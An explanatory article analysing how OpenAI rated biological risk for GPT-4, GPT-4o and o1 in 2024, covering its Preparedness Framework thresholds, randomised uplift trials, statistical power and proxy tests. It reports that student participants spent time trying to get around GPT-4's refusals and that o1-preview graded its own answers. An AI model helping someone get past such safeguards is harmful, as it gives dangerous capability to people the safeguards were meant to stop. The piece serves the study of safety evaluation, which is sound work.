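# Proxy tests and human uplift trials in OpenAI's 2024 biological risk ratings

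## December 2023: how OpenAI defined Medium and High biological risk

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can answer detailed questions about biology and chemistry, so their developers test whether the answers could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI rates its most capable models for this risk. In 2024 it rated its o1 models "Medium", meaning that they could help experts reproduce a known threat but could not enable people with only basic training to create one. OpenAI had run randomised trials with human participants on two earlier models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For o1 it relied on written questions, expert opinion and the judgment of an internal committee, and critics doubted that this was enough to distinguish a Medium model from one at the next level, "High".

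The terms Medium and High come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. In it, OpenAI described how it would look for catastrophic risks in its models and respond to any it found. A risk counted as catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The company tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

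OpenAI's new Preparedness team, announced that October in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, worked out the details. Aleksander Madry, on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team, which had only four members when the framework came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Madry told a US Senate forum that he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurement (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). The beta framework applied throughout 2024. OpenAI replaced it in April 2025 with a revised *Preparedness Framework* and was rewriting the rules again by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

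### The four levels

In each category a model could be Low, Medium, High or Critical. For CBRN, OpenAI gave these definitions and reasons:

| Level | Definition | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model gives information relevant to creating a CBRN threat, but of "comparable utility to existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines. | Little changes, because people already have those resources. |
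| Medium | The model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that makes existing experts in advanced CBRN-related fields better able to create a known threat. | Users may learn critical information faster, or get more flexible explanations of it. The risk stays limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". |
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector, or its "meaningfully improved assistance" enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field (an introductory undergraduate biology course, for example) to create a CBRN threat. | Even a weak novel threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences may be poor or absent. Bringing in people with basic training is "a major increase in accessibility" and calls for "drastic action". |
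| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all can create a known one, or the model can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. | Such a model could lead to millions of deaths, or to attacks on an unprecedented scale. |

A model can reach High by either of two routes. On the expert route, it helps the same kind of user as at Medium, but to create a new threat instead of a known one. On the novice route, it helps a novice create a threat, which may be the same one that a Medium model helps an expert make. OpenAI used the word "known" for Medium and Critical but not for the novice route, so a novice's threat would count whether it was old or new. Evidence about one route need not bear on the other, since a model might give a specialist good ideas but be of no practical use to a student.

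On the novice route, the line between Medium and High depends on who can succeed with the model's help. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a veteran virologist and to a student fresh from an introductory course, and the answer leaves out a step. The virologist notices, fills the gap from experience and succeeds, while the student doesn't realize anything is missing and fails. This model is Medium, but it becomes High if its answers improve enough for the student to succeed too. The change may not be obvious from the text of the answers. To rate a model Medium rather than High is therefore to claim that people with basic training would still fail when using it. The expert route also concerns a person working with a model, but the uncertainty is about what the specialist could invent.

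The definitions also use different verbs. A Medium model *increases the ability* of experts who might have succeeded without it, whereas a High model *enables* people to succeed. OpenAI did not quantify either effect for CBRN or define "meaningfully", though for cybersecurity it suggested that a Medium model might save operators more than half their time on key tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess" in his commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He doubted that much separated "anyone" from an undergraduate who has taken one course, since a few billion people could probably get through the relevant parts of introductory biology in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. He was criticizing the line between High and Critical, but the problem also affects the line between Medium and High, because it is hard to classify users by their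 training when the model can train them.

### What hung on the rating, and who gave it

OpenAI promised to score each model before and after "mitigations", the safety measures that make a model harder to misuse. The pre-mitigation score was for a research version without the training that makes the released model refuse dangerous requests. Testers were to push this version towards the worst case they knew of, using tailored prompts or extra training for the specific misuse.

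OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after mitigations. If a model scored High before mitigations, OpenAI had to tighten its security against theft of the model and delay release until safeguards, which might include limiting access to trusted parties, brought its post-mitigation score down to Medium. If a model still scored Critical after mitigations, OpenAI could not develop it further. Moving from Low to Medium triggered none of these requirements. High was therefore the lowest rating that required OpenAI to act, and a High-risk model rated too low could reach the public without safeguards that the framework required.

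Two early readers worried about how close a model might come to that boundary. Zach Stein-Perlman, who comments on AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness framework* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had promised a "safety buffer" by designing its tests to go off somewhat below the level of ability that worried it. OpenAI promised to forecast its models' abilities but had no real equivalent. Mowshowitz was comfortable enough with releasing a model that exactly reaches Medium, but not with releasing one merely because it "has not met High in internal tests", since no small team can find everything in a model that internet users will find later. OpenAI's rule gives both kinds of model the same rating, though they can be very different.

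The Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee with members from across the company, judged the strength of the evidence and made a recommendation, which its chair sent on with a draft of possible next steps. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, made the final decision. The board of directors saw the documents and could reverse that decision. The board's power to do so drew most of the press attention, because the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a month earlier and he had then returned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* led with it.

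The advisory group could not block decisions, and OpenAI stated that it had no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appointed the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without the group's advice. Mowshowitz would have preferred all four parties to hold a veto, and recalled the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not stop it. Nine days before the framework was published, someone at Madry's (2023) talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, said they saw a selection bias in a safety committee made up entirely of OpenAI employees. Madry agreed that people with similar experiences fall into groupthink and said that the company also wanted outside input. The framework provided for independent audits of the test results, at intervals set by the advisory group or when leadership or the board asked for one.

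Some of this structure has since changed. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee to oversee major releases (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Uplift, trials and proxy tests

To judge whether a student would succeed with a model's help, researchers need to know the model's *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with existing resources such as the internet. OpenAI makes this comparison at the lowest level of its scale, where a Low model is about as useful as a textbook. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), leading AI organisations define uplift in contradictory ways, and OpenAI seldom uses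 the word, or uses it to mean one model's improvement over another rather than an improvement in how people perform.

An *uplift trial* measures uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing their results. Random assignment is necessary because the more capable participants might otherwise all choose the model, making it impossible to separate their skill from the model's help. A *proxy test* measures something easier, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory protocols, as a substitute for measuring uplift. The OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses a similar term, "proxy evaluations", for OpenAI's own biology question sets.

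Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot helps beginners bake bread. For a trial, it recruits 100 people who have never baked and gives each of them a kitchen, ingredients and a week. It randomly assigns 50 of them to use the chatbot and the internet, and the other 50 to use the internet alone. Judges who don't know which group each loaf came from decide whether it is good. If 30 people succeed with the chatbot and 20 without it, the success rates are 60% and 40%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points.

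In a proxy test, the company asks the chatbot 100 questions about bread, and nobody bakes. The chatbot gets 90 right, perhaps more than a professional baker would. That score is useful to know, as a score of 10 would have been, but it measures only the chatbot's performance. To conclude that beginners could bake bread with the chatbot's help, one has to assume that they will ask the right questions, spot the one answer in ten that is wrong, and have the manual skill to carry out the right answers.

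That last assumption involves *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and rarely write down, such as how a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready. The 2014 article *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites an argument by Collins that even a bread machine with a manual takes some tacit knowledge to use. The article also reviews a disagreement about weapons. One study of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to develop biological weapons, suggested that biology requires more hands-on knowledge than chemistry, while another author held that all scientific research depends on such knowledge. OpenAI listed tacit knowledge among the things a Medium model might give an expert, but a written test can cover only the part that someone has put into words.

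A *wet lab* is a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials, rather than working on paper or a computer. An uplift trial doesn't have to take place in one. Experimenters can randomise participants and have them write a plan instead of carrying it out. Such a trial measures uplift in writing plans, and applying its result to lab work still requires the assumption that the uplift carries over.

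Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of biology benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. These benchmarks cover factual knowledge and short computer tasks. They do not test hands-on skill or show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model capable of giving it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls human trials the "gold standard" for judging how useful a model is as a science assistant. It adds that developers use other tests because a trial can take weeks and new models are released too quickly for each to get such labour-intensive testing.

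### The evidence that OpenAI pictured

OpenAI's framework included a sample scorecard to illustrate the evidence for a rating. It described an imaginary model with a CBRN rating of Low, and had "X%" where the results would go. All three pieces of evidence for that rating compared groups of people, under the heading "GPT vs search". In the first, biology professionals with doctorates did a written task on biological threats, using either GPT and a search engine or a search engine alone. Those with GPT did no better on accuracy, completeness or innovation. The second had the same design and result, but the participants were undergraduates with some coursework in biology. The third compared how well participants could find suppliers. OpenAI did not mention random assignment, but with it each comparison would be an uplift trial, though one done on paper.

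The choice of participants closely follows the definitions. The professionals correspond to the experts in the Medium level, and the undergraduates to the people with basic training on the novice route to High. If GPT had helped the professionals but not the undergraduates, that would have been a natural reason to rate the model Medium. OpenAI's cybersecurity example included multiple-choice questions for the model to answer alone, with a human score for comparison, but its CBRN example included no comparable test of the model alone.

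None of this was binding on OpenAI, which stated that the specifics of the scorecard were "purely for illustrative purposes" and described its thresholds from Medium to Critical as "speculative" and open to refinement by later research. It committed to testing often, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, but not to any particular test. Stein-Perlman noted at the time that OpenAI was "adopting" a framework whose tests were all still illustrations and whose real scorecard did not yet exist. A biologist whom Mowshowitz cites dismissed the proposed procedure as nonsense that no scientist seemed to have worked on. Mowshowitz thought this was too harsh because the document was never meant as a usable protocol, but he also wanted scientists to turn it into one.

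Madry had set a stricter standard in his talk, saying that anyone who declares that something is not a risk yet had "better be very confident" of having a good basis for it. In January 2024, OpenAI published its first real comparison of people with and without a model. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* studied GPT-4 with 100 participants.

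## January and August 2024: the randomised trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The GPT-4 study closely followed the sample scorecard that OpenAI had published six weeks earlier. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half the biologists and half the students to use only the internet, and the rest to use GPT-4 as well, which made four groups of 25. OpenAI believed this was the largest human trial so far of AI's effect on access to dangerous biological information.

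Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat. Each participant attempted all five in random order. Participants looked up information and wrote out their answers, taking roughly 20 to 30 minutes per task, and did not handle any biological material. A Gryphon expert with a doctorate in virology graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI checked them with an automated grader.

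Each answer received three scores out of 10. Accuracy measured whether it contained all the key steps, and a 10 meant that the task was completed successfully. Completeness measured whether it contained the tacit information needed to carry out those steps, and innovation measured whether it offered a new approach. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

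OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. This version was close to what OpenAI's framework called a pre-mitigation model. The students had the standard version, which often refuses such questions. If the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, the reason could be their training, the version they used, or both.

### Small gains and a disputed correction

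Experts' mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, compared with 0.25 points for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI suspected that some of this difference was stylistic, because a language model writes out every relevant detail, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it. Innovation scores were low in every group. GPT-4 did not save people time or make the tasks feel easier. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet.

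In OpenAI's analysis, none of these differences was statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of measure, task and group. Even if GPT-4 were useless, each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of at least one. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, the threshold for each is 1%.

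In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have needed the correction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called the reasoning behind this footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the Bonferroni correction is for cases where a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one looks interesting, whereas OpenAI had a single obvious question from the start, whether people are more accurate with the model. He thought that OpenAI had, probably by accident, under-reported a result that really was significant.

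Marcus is right that one overall test suits that question better than several separate ones. The overall result would be more convincing if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data, but it did not report doing so. Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results were not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they would have raised all five. Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached the high score with GPT-4 and only 1 of 25 without it, a fourfold difference. But if chance alone divided five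 high scorers between two groups of 25, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

### What 25 people per group can detect

A non-significant result may mean that the model makes no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect the difference it makes. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for 80%.

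Power calculations express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. With 25 people in each of two groups, chance typically shifts the difference between the group averages by √(2/25), or about 0.28 standard deviations. This is the standard error. In a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, a result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the line. The smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect is therefore:

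(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.283 ≈ 0.70 standard deviations

An effect of this size is large enough to move someone from the middle of the internet-only group to above about 76% of it. If correcting for five tasks lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1%, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.326 and the smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.90 standard deviations. Correcting for all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant would raise it to about 1.1.

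Converting these figures into points requires knowing how much individual scores varied. The table uses a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10, assumed for illustration.

| False-alarm rate | Smallest gain that 25 people per group can reliably detect | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points | People needed per group to detect 0.88 points reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 points | 46% | 64 |
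| 1% | 1.8 points | 22% | 104 |

On this assumption, the trial would miss a real gain of 0.88 points more than half the time without the correction, and nearly four times out of five with it. Even at the 5% level, OpenAI would have needed about 790 people per group to detect a gain as small as the students' 0.25 points.

Combining the tasks makes a gain easier to detect, because a person's good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancels out. If the five scores were unrelated, the standard deviation of a person's average would fall from 2 points to 2/√5, or about 0.9. A gain of 0.88 points would then be almost a full standard deviation, which a trial with 25 people per group can detect. In practice, a good researcher will tend to do well on several tasks, so averaging removes less of the variation than this. Averaging is still a plausible explanation for how total accuracy could be significant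 when no single task was.

OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects, but summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" suggests an upper limit that the trial did not establish. With the same illustrative standard deviation of 2 points, a measured gain of 0.88 is compatible with a true gain from slightly below zero to about 2 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the result as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

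OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. It noted that most modern statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, because scientists worry about announcing effects that don't exist. In a test of model risk, a false negative may be much worse, because missing a dangerous model is more serious than taking unnecessary precautions. OpenAI wanted its trial to work as a "tripwire", which would be of little use if it often missed real dangers.

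A trial can detect smaller effects without recruiting more people if it accepts more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, groups of 25 could reliably detect an effect of 0.48 standard deviations rather than 0.70. OpenAI did not propose a particular rate, and the correction it applied lowered the false-alarm rate. Others have since suggested relying less on such calculations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, treats statistical power as less of a constraint on small studies that aim to describe how people work with AI.

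### How much uplift would matter

Even if measured perfectly, a gain of 0.88 points would have unclear implications for safety. An answer that improves from 3 to 4 out of 10 still won't work, while one that improves from 7 to 8 may be close to working. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. With thresholds of 9 or 10, too few people qualified to analyse the results, except on one task.

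Luca Righetti (2024) pointed out in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that the threshold of 8 was fairly arbitrary. The results also depend heavily on who does the grading. OpenAI conceded that converting scores into a risk threshold "turns out to be difficult". It did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and expected the answer to change as technology made it easier to turn written instructions into physical results. It called for research on how to set such thresholds in advance.

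*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, argues that even randomised trials are hard to interpret unless researchers specify the threshold in advance. OpenAI's framework had left "meaningfully" undefined, so the company had an estimate of the improvement from the GPT-4 trial but no agreed way to decide whether it was meaningful.

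Under the scoring method, a participant who missed an early step received no points for later steps in the same part of the answer, even if those were correct. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who found nothing useful. OpenAI's reason was that failing at a basic step would prevent success at everything after it. That is sensible if the aim is to predict whether a plan would work, but it can hide how close people came to succeeding. If a slightly better model supplied the one missing step, scores would jump suddenly, with little warning from the previous trial.

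### The limits that OpenAI listed

OpenAI published a long list of the trial's limitations, several of which could have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was:

- Participants worked in supervised sessions of at most five hours, while a real attacker could take months. The limit may not have mattered much for these particular tasks, because only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median time was about three hours.
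- GPT-4 had no tools, such as web browsing or data analysis, which could have made it considerably more helpful.
- People worked alone, although some past attackers worked in groups.
- Using GPT-4 was optional, and a small but notable share of those who had it never did. Their scores still counted towards the GPT-4 group's average.

Another problem with the students' results is that many students met refusals. A simple keyword check found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4, compared with about 1% of the experts' conversations. OpenAI observed that students spent a "non-trivial" amount of time trying to get around the safety training. This lost time is some evidence of how well the released model's safeguards worked, but weaker evidence of the model's underlying ability to help a novice, which a pre-mitigation score was meant to capture.

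Refusals also hindered some teams in an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. As Walsh recounts, RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan attacks on paper, and found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so RAND added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a chatbot, and the added team's skill at reading scientific literature may have contributed to its score, along with its skill with the models. OpenAI thought that its larger sample and its research-only model might help explain why it saw some uplift and RAND did not.

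Another limitation is that the students were, by OpenAI's own account, not a typical undergraduate group. They had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. OpenAI had required at least one biology course. For their biology participants, Gupta and colleagues also required one relevant college course, but they excluded anyone who had completed a major or minor in the field. That rule fits the High definition better, because testing people who already know a good deal can't show whether a model would enable someone with only basic training.

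The last two limitations came from the trial's design. It measured access to information about known threats, and did not test whether GPT-4 could help anyone create a novel one or carry out physical work. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, OpenAI suspected that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. If so, even a large uplift in written answers might add little danger until those other obstacles became easier to overcome.

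### Why OpenAI ran few such trials

OpenAI called trials with human participants the "gold standard" but said it could not run them freely because of their cost, security concerns and the danger of the information.

According to Walsh, OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. At that rate, five-hour sessions for 50 experts would cost $25,000, and the company also had to pay for students, graders, software and secure premises. It looked for savings but found that most of the expense came from security requirements it would not relax and from the hours a thorough trial takes. OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The experts worked at a secure site, where proctors monitored them and staff confiscated their phones.

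The third reason, which is specific to this field, is that new participants in each trial learn something about biological threats, and the number of people with such knowledge will keep growing if other companies run trials too. OpenAI used a different biological agent and process for each task so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. It also deliberately limited the number of participants.

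This conflicts with the need for statistical power. Under the illustrative assumptions in the table, reliably detecting the experts' gain at the 1% level would take 104 people per group, or 416 across four groups. OpenAI would have had to vet four times as many people, expose them all to hazardous material, and repeat the process with new participants for the next model. A proxy test avoids both the vetting and the exposure.

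In 2024, OpenAI was one of the few organisations that could run such trials on its models, but it had an interest in finding them safe because its release plans depended on the results. Independent researchers might have had less of a conflict of interest, but Walsh noted that outside funding alone would not give academics or non-profits access to unreleased or modified models, such as the research-only GPT-4.

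### GPT-4o: a bigger boost and a Low rating

OpenAI ran a second trial for GPT-4o, a faster model that can also process speech and images. It published the results on 8 August 2024 in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Gryphon again helped to write questions and grading rubrics for the five stages. This time OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to one of three arms, in which they answered with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research-only GPT-4o specially trained to answer dangerous questions directly.

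The new design fixed one flaw of the GPT-4 trial by giving novices access to a model without refusals. OpenAI could now compare novices with experts on equal terms, and separate the effect of the safety training from the effect of the model's knowledge. However, OpenAI did not state whether everyone with the model also had the internet, as in the GPT-4 trial. If they didn't, the trial compared GPT-4o with the internet as alternatives, when a real user could have both.

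OpenAI reported the GPT-4o results only as a bar chart of "pass rates", with 30 bars for the five stages, two kinds of participant and three arms. Its one-paragraph description of the trial did not give the number of participants, the score that counted as a pass, or any test of significance. OpenAI had written several thousand words about the GPT-4 trial, including a list of its weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, recommends that developers make clear what an uplift trial does and doesn't have the power to show, which readers could not work out from the GPT-4o results.

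The bars suggested a substantial effect. Righetti later estimated from them that novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. He estimated 30–50% for experts with the internet, so novices with the model appear to have done better than experts without it. Another commentator also saw a clear boost, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its text, and was puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts.

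These figures are read from a chart, and without the number of participants nobody outside OpenAI can say how precise they are. But the differences look too large to dismiss as noise if the groups were similar in size to those in the GPT-4 trial. For example, if 6 of 25 novices passed with the internet and 15 of 25 with the model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour only about 1% of the time.

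OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats, following the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI explained only that the model "does not advance biological threat creation capabilities sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold", and did not say where that threshold lay or how the trial's results compared with it.

One possible defence is that Medium concerns experts. A boost for novices does not show that GPT-4o improved an expert's ability to create a known threat, so the most striking part of the chart may have had no bearing on Medium. But High concerns people with basic training, so if novices' scores count under the framework, they are evidence about a more serious level than the one OpenAI was ruling out. The chart also included experts with each version of the model, but OpenAI did not discuss how much they had gained.

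OpenAI could also have reasoned that better answers on written tasks don't amount to a greater ability to create a threat. That may well be true, but the same reasoning would apply to the sample scorecard, where OpenAI had used the absence of any improvement on written tasks as evidence for a Low rating. If no improvement is evidence for a Low rating, a large improvement should be evidence against it, though not conclusive evidence.

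A third possibility is that OpenAI considered the improvement real but not "meaningful". OpenAI set a clearer standard for persuasion in the same report. It registered thresholds in advance, and GPT-4o's text marginally crossed into Medium after outperforming human-written material in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI mentioned no such thresholds for biology, and without them it could accept or discount almost any result after seeing it.

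A Medium rating for biology would not have changed GPT-4o's overall rating, which was already Medium because of the persuasion result, and it would not have delayed the release or required new safeguards. OpenAI's decision to rate biology Low mattered more for later models, because the company had treated an apparently large gain in a randomised trial as compatible with its lowest rating and had not explained why.

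The same report included a proxy test, a set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. GPT-4o scored 69% by consensus@10, meaning OpenAI asked each question ten times and graded the most common answer. OpenAI gave no score for human experts, so a reader could not tell whether 69% was good or bad.

### What the trials could say about High

On the novice route to High, a written trial can more easily provide evidence that a model falls short of the rating than that it meets it. If people with basic training use a model and still write plans that leave out essential steps, they would probably fail in a laboratory too, where they'd need both a good plan and the skill to carry it out. The GPT-4 trial offered some evidence of this kind because, as Marcus noted, few of the students reached the 8-out-of-10 threshold even with the model. That evidence was limited,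 since only 25 students had GPT-4 and the version they used sometimes refused to help.

The GPT-4o trial provided weaker evidence against a High rating. If more than half of the novices could pass the written tasks with the model's help, their answers no longer gave a strong reason to think they would fail in practice. The case against a High rating then depended on novices being unable to do the laboratory work, which OpenAI had not measured. A high pass rate on the written tasks would not show that GPT-4o deserved a High rating either, since the uplift might not carry over to the laboratory.

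Neither trial provided much evidence about the expert route, which requires a novel threat. GPT-4 did not raise innovation scores, but OpenAI noted that participants may have relied on familiar methods because those were enough to complete the tasks. OpenAI also thought models were unlikely to help with novel threats before they could speed up access to information about existing ones, but the trial could not test this prediction.

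Righetti proposed a much harder trial to get a convincing answer about novices. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a secure laboratory, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. He imagined giving each person $50,000 and perhaps three months. Even then, he expected people to disagree about who counts as a non-expert, and about whether a success rate of 5%, or only one of 50%, would be frightening enough to justify drastic action.

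## September 2024: o1-preview is rated Medium without a controlled trial

Five weeks after publishing the GPT-4o results, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it rated one level higher than GPT-4o for biological risk. The first was an early version of a model called o1, and the second was a faster version that was particularly good at coding. OpenAI had trained both to reason through a problem at length before answering.

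OpenAI (2024) published its evidence on 12 September in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*. It found that the models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which met the threshold for Medium. It also found that they do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI considered the risk from experts limited, for the reason it had given in its framework, but thought the models' usefulness to them might be an early sign of future developments.

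OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because of its finding about experts, while its finding about non-experts kept the model below High on the novice route. OpenAI made no finding about the expert route to High, which depends on whether a specialist could use the model to develop a novel threat, and reported no test of this until December. The rating covered all CBRN threats, but the tests were about biology, which OpenAI considered the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. OpenAI also ran several public question sets on biology and chemistry but did not report the results.

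OpenAI did not run an uplift trial for o1-preview and did not explain why. It also did not say which tests supported which finding, but the abilities it listed for each test make the match fairly clear. Long-form questions, expert comparisons and a week of expert use covered the information needed for planning. Multiple-choice tests and a set of computer tasks covered laboratory skill, tacit knowledge and automation, so they were relevant to whether a model could make up for what a novice lacks.

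### The evidence that o1-preview helps experts

For the long-form questions, the models wrote answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI called ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific helped design the questions and grading rubrics. Pre-mitigation versions of o1-preview and o1-mini did well on the last four stages, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on ideation. OpenAI described the improvements as "significant uplifts", but it was comparing models with each other, and nobody used the models to do the task.

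In the GPT-4 trial, human experts graded the answers and an automated grader checked them. This time OpenAI used the pre-mitigation o1-preview to grade its own answers and those of the other two models. A biosecurity expert checked the grading, and OpenAI adjusted the rubric and the grader based on the expert's feedback. It did not report how many answers the expert checked, or how often the expert and the model agreed. When a model grades its own work, the same error that produced a wrong answer may also lead it to mark that answer as correct. A detailed rubric reduces this risk because the grader mostly has to look for specific points, but without the agreement rate, readers can't tell by how much.

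For the expert comparisons, OpenAI recruited 44 biology experts instead of using an automated grader. In 5,575 comparisons, the experts saw two answers to a long-form question, one written by a model and one by a human expert. They judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI formatted the human answers to control for differences in style, presumably so that the judges could not tell which was which, though it did not state that the comparisons were blind.

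The human answers came from experts in the GPT-4o trial who had worked with only the internet. For each comparison, OpenAI randomly picked one of the group's three best answers. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model's answer, with 50% meaning no overall preference.

| Pre-mitigation model | More accurate | Easier to understand | Easier to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
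| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |

OpenAI gave no overall figures for the post-mitigation models, because they consistently refused to answer at some stages.

This is the best evidence in the card for the finding about experts. Judges compared o1-preview's answers with the best answers experts had produced using the internet, and a typical expert's answer would have been worse than those. If the judges were right, a typical expert could have improved their answer just by copying o1-preview's.

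The result is less precise than the number of comparisons suggests, because each judge made well over 100 of them and the judges saw the same few human answers repeatedly. OpenAI's wording suggests one question per stage, which would mean at most 15 human answers in total. Divided evenly among the five model versions that OpenAI included, 5,575 comparisons is about 1,100 for each, and if those were all independent, the margin of error on 72% would be less than 3 percentage points. The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is probably still real. Even if the repetition made the comparisons equivalent to only a tenth as many independent ones, the 21-point gap in accuracy would be more than three standard errors.

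The gap is harder to interpret as evidence for the rating, because a slight preference for one answer counts the same as a judgment that the other is useless. A win rate of 72% could therefore reflect a large improvement or a small but consistent one. The result for GPT-4o also raises a problem for OpenAI's ratings. The judges rated it about as accurate as the best experts with the internet, and OpenAI called it "competitive" with them on all three measures. But OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low, the level for a model about as useful as existing resources. A typical expert could have gained by copying from GPT-4o too, so the line between Low and Medium must have depended on how much better the answers were, and OpenAI did not specify how much was enough.

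The comparisons also have some bearing on novices, who can copy out an answer as easily as experts can. The judges rated o1-preview's procedures easier to carry out than the human experts' in 74% of comparisons, and o1-mini's in 80%. If they were right, the models had slightly reduced the skill the work requires. However, the judges were experts who only imagined doing the work. They may have overlooked a missing step that they would have filled in without thinking, as in the case of the virologist and the student.

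In December, OpenAI (2024) repeated the comparison for the full o1 model with 46 experts, who preferred the model's answers 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for understanding and 80% for ease of execution.

### Six experts and a missing comparison

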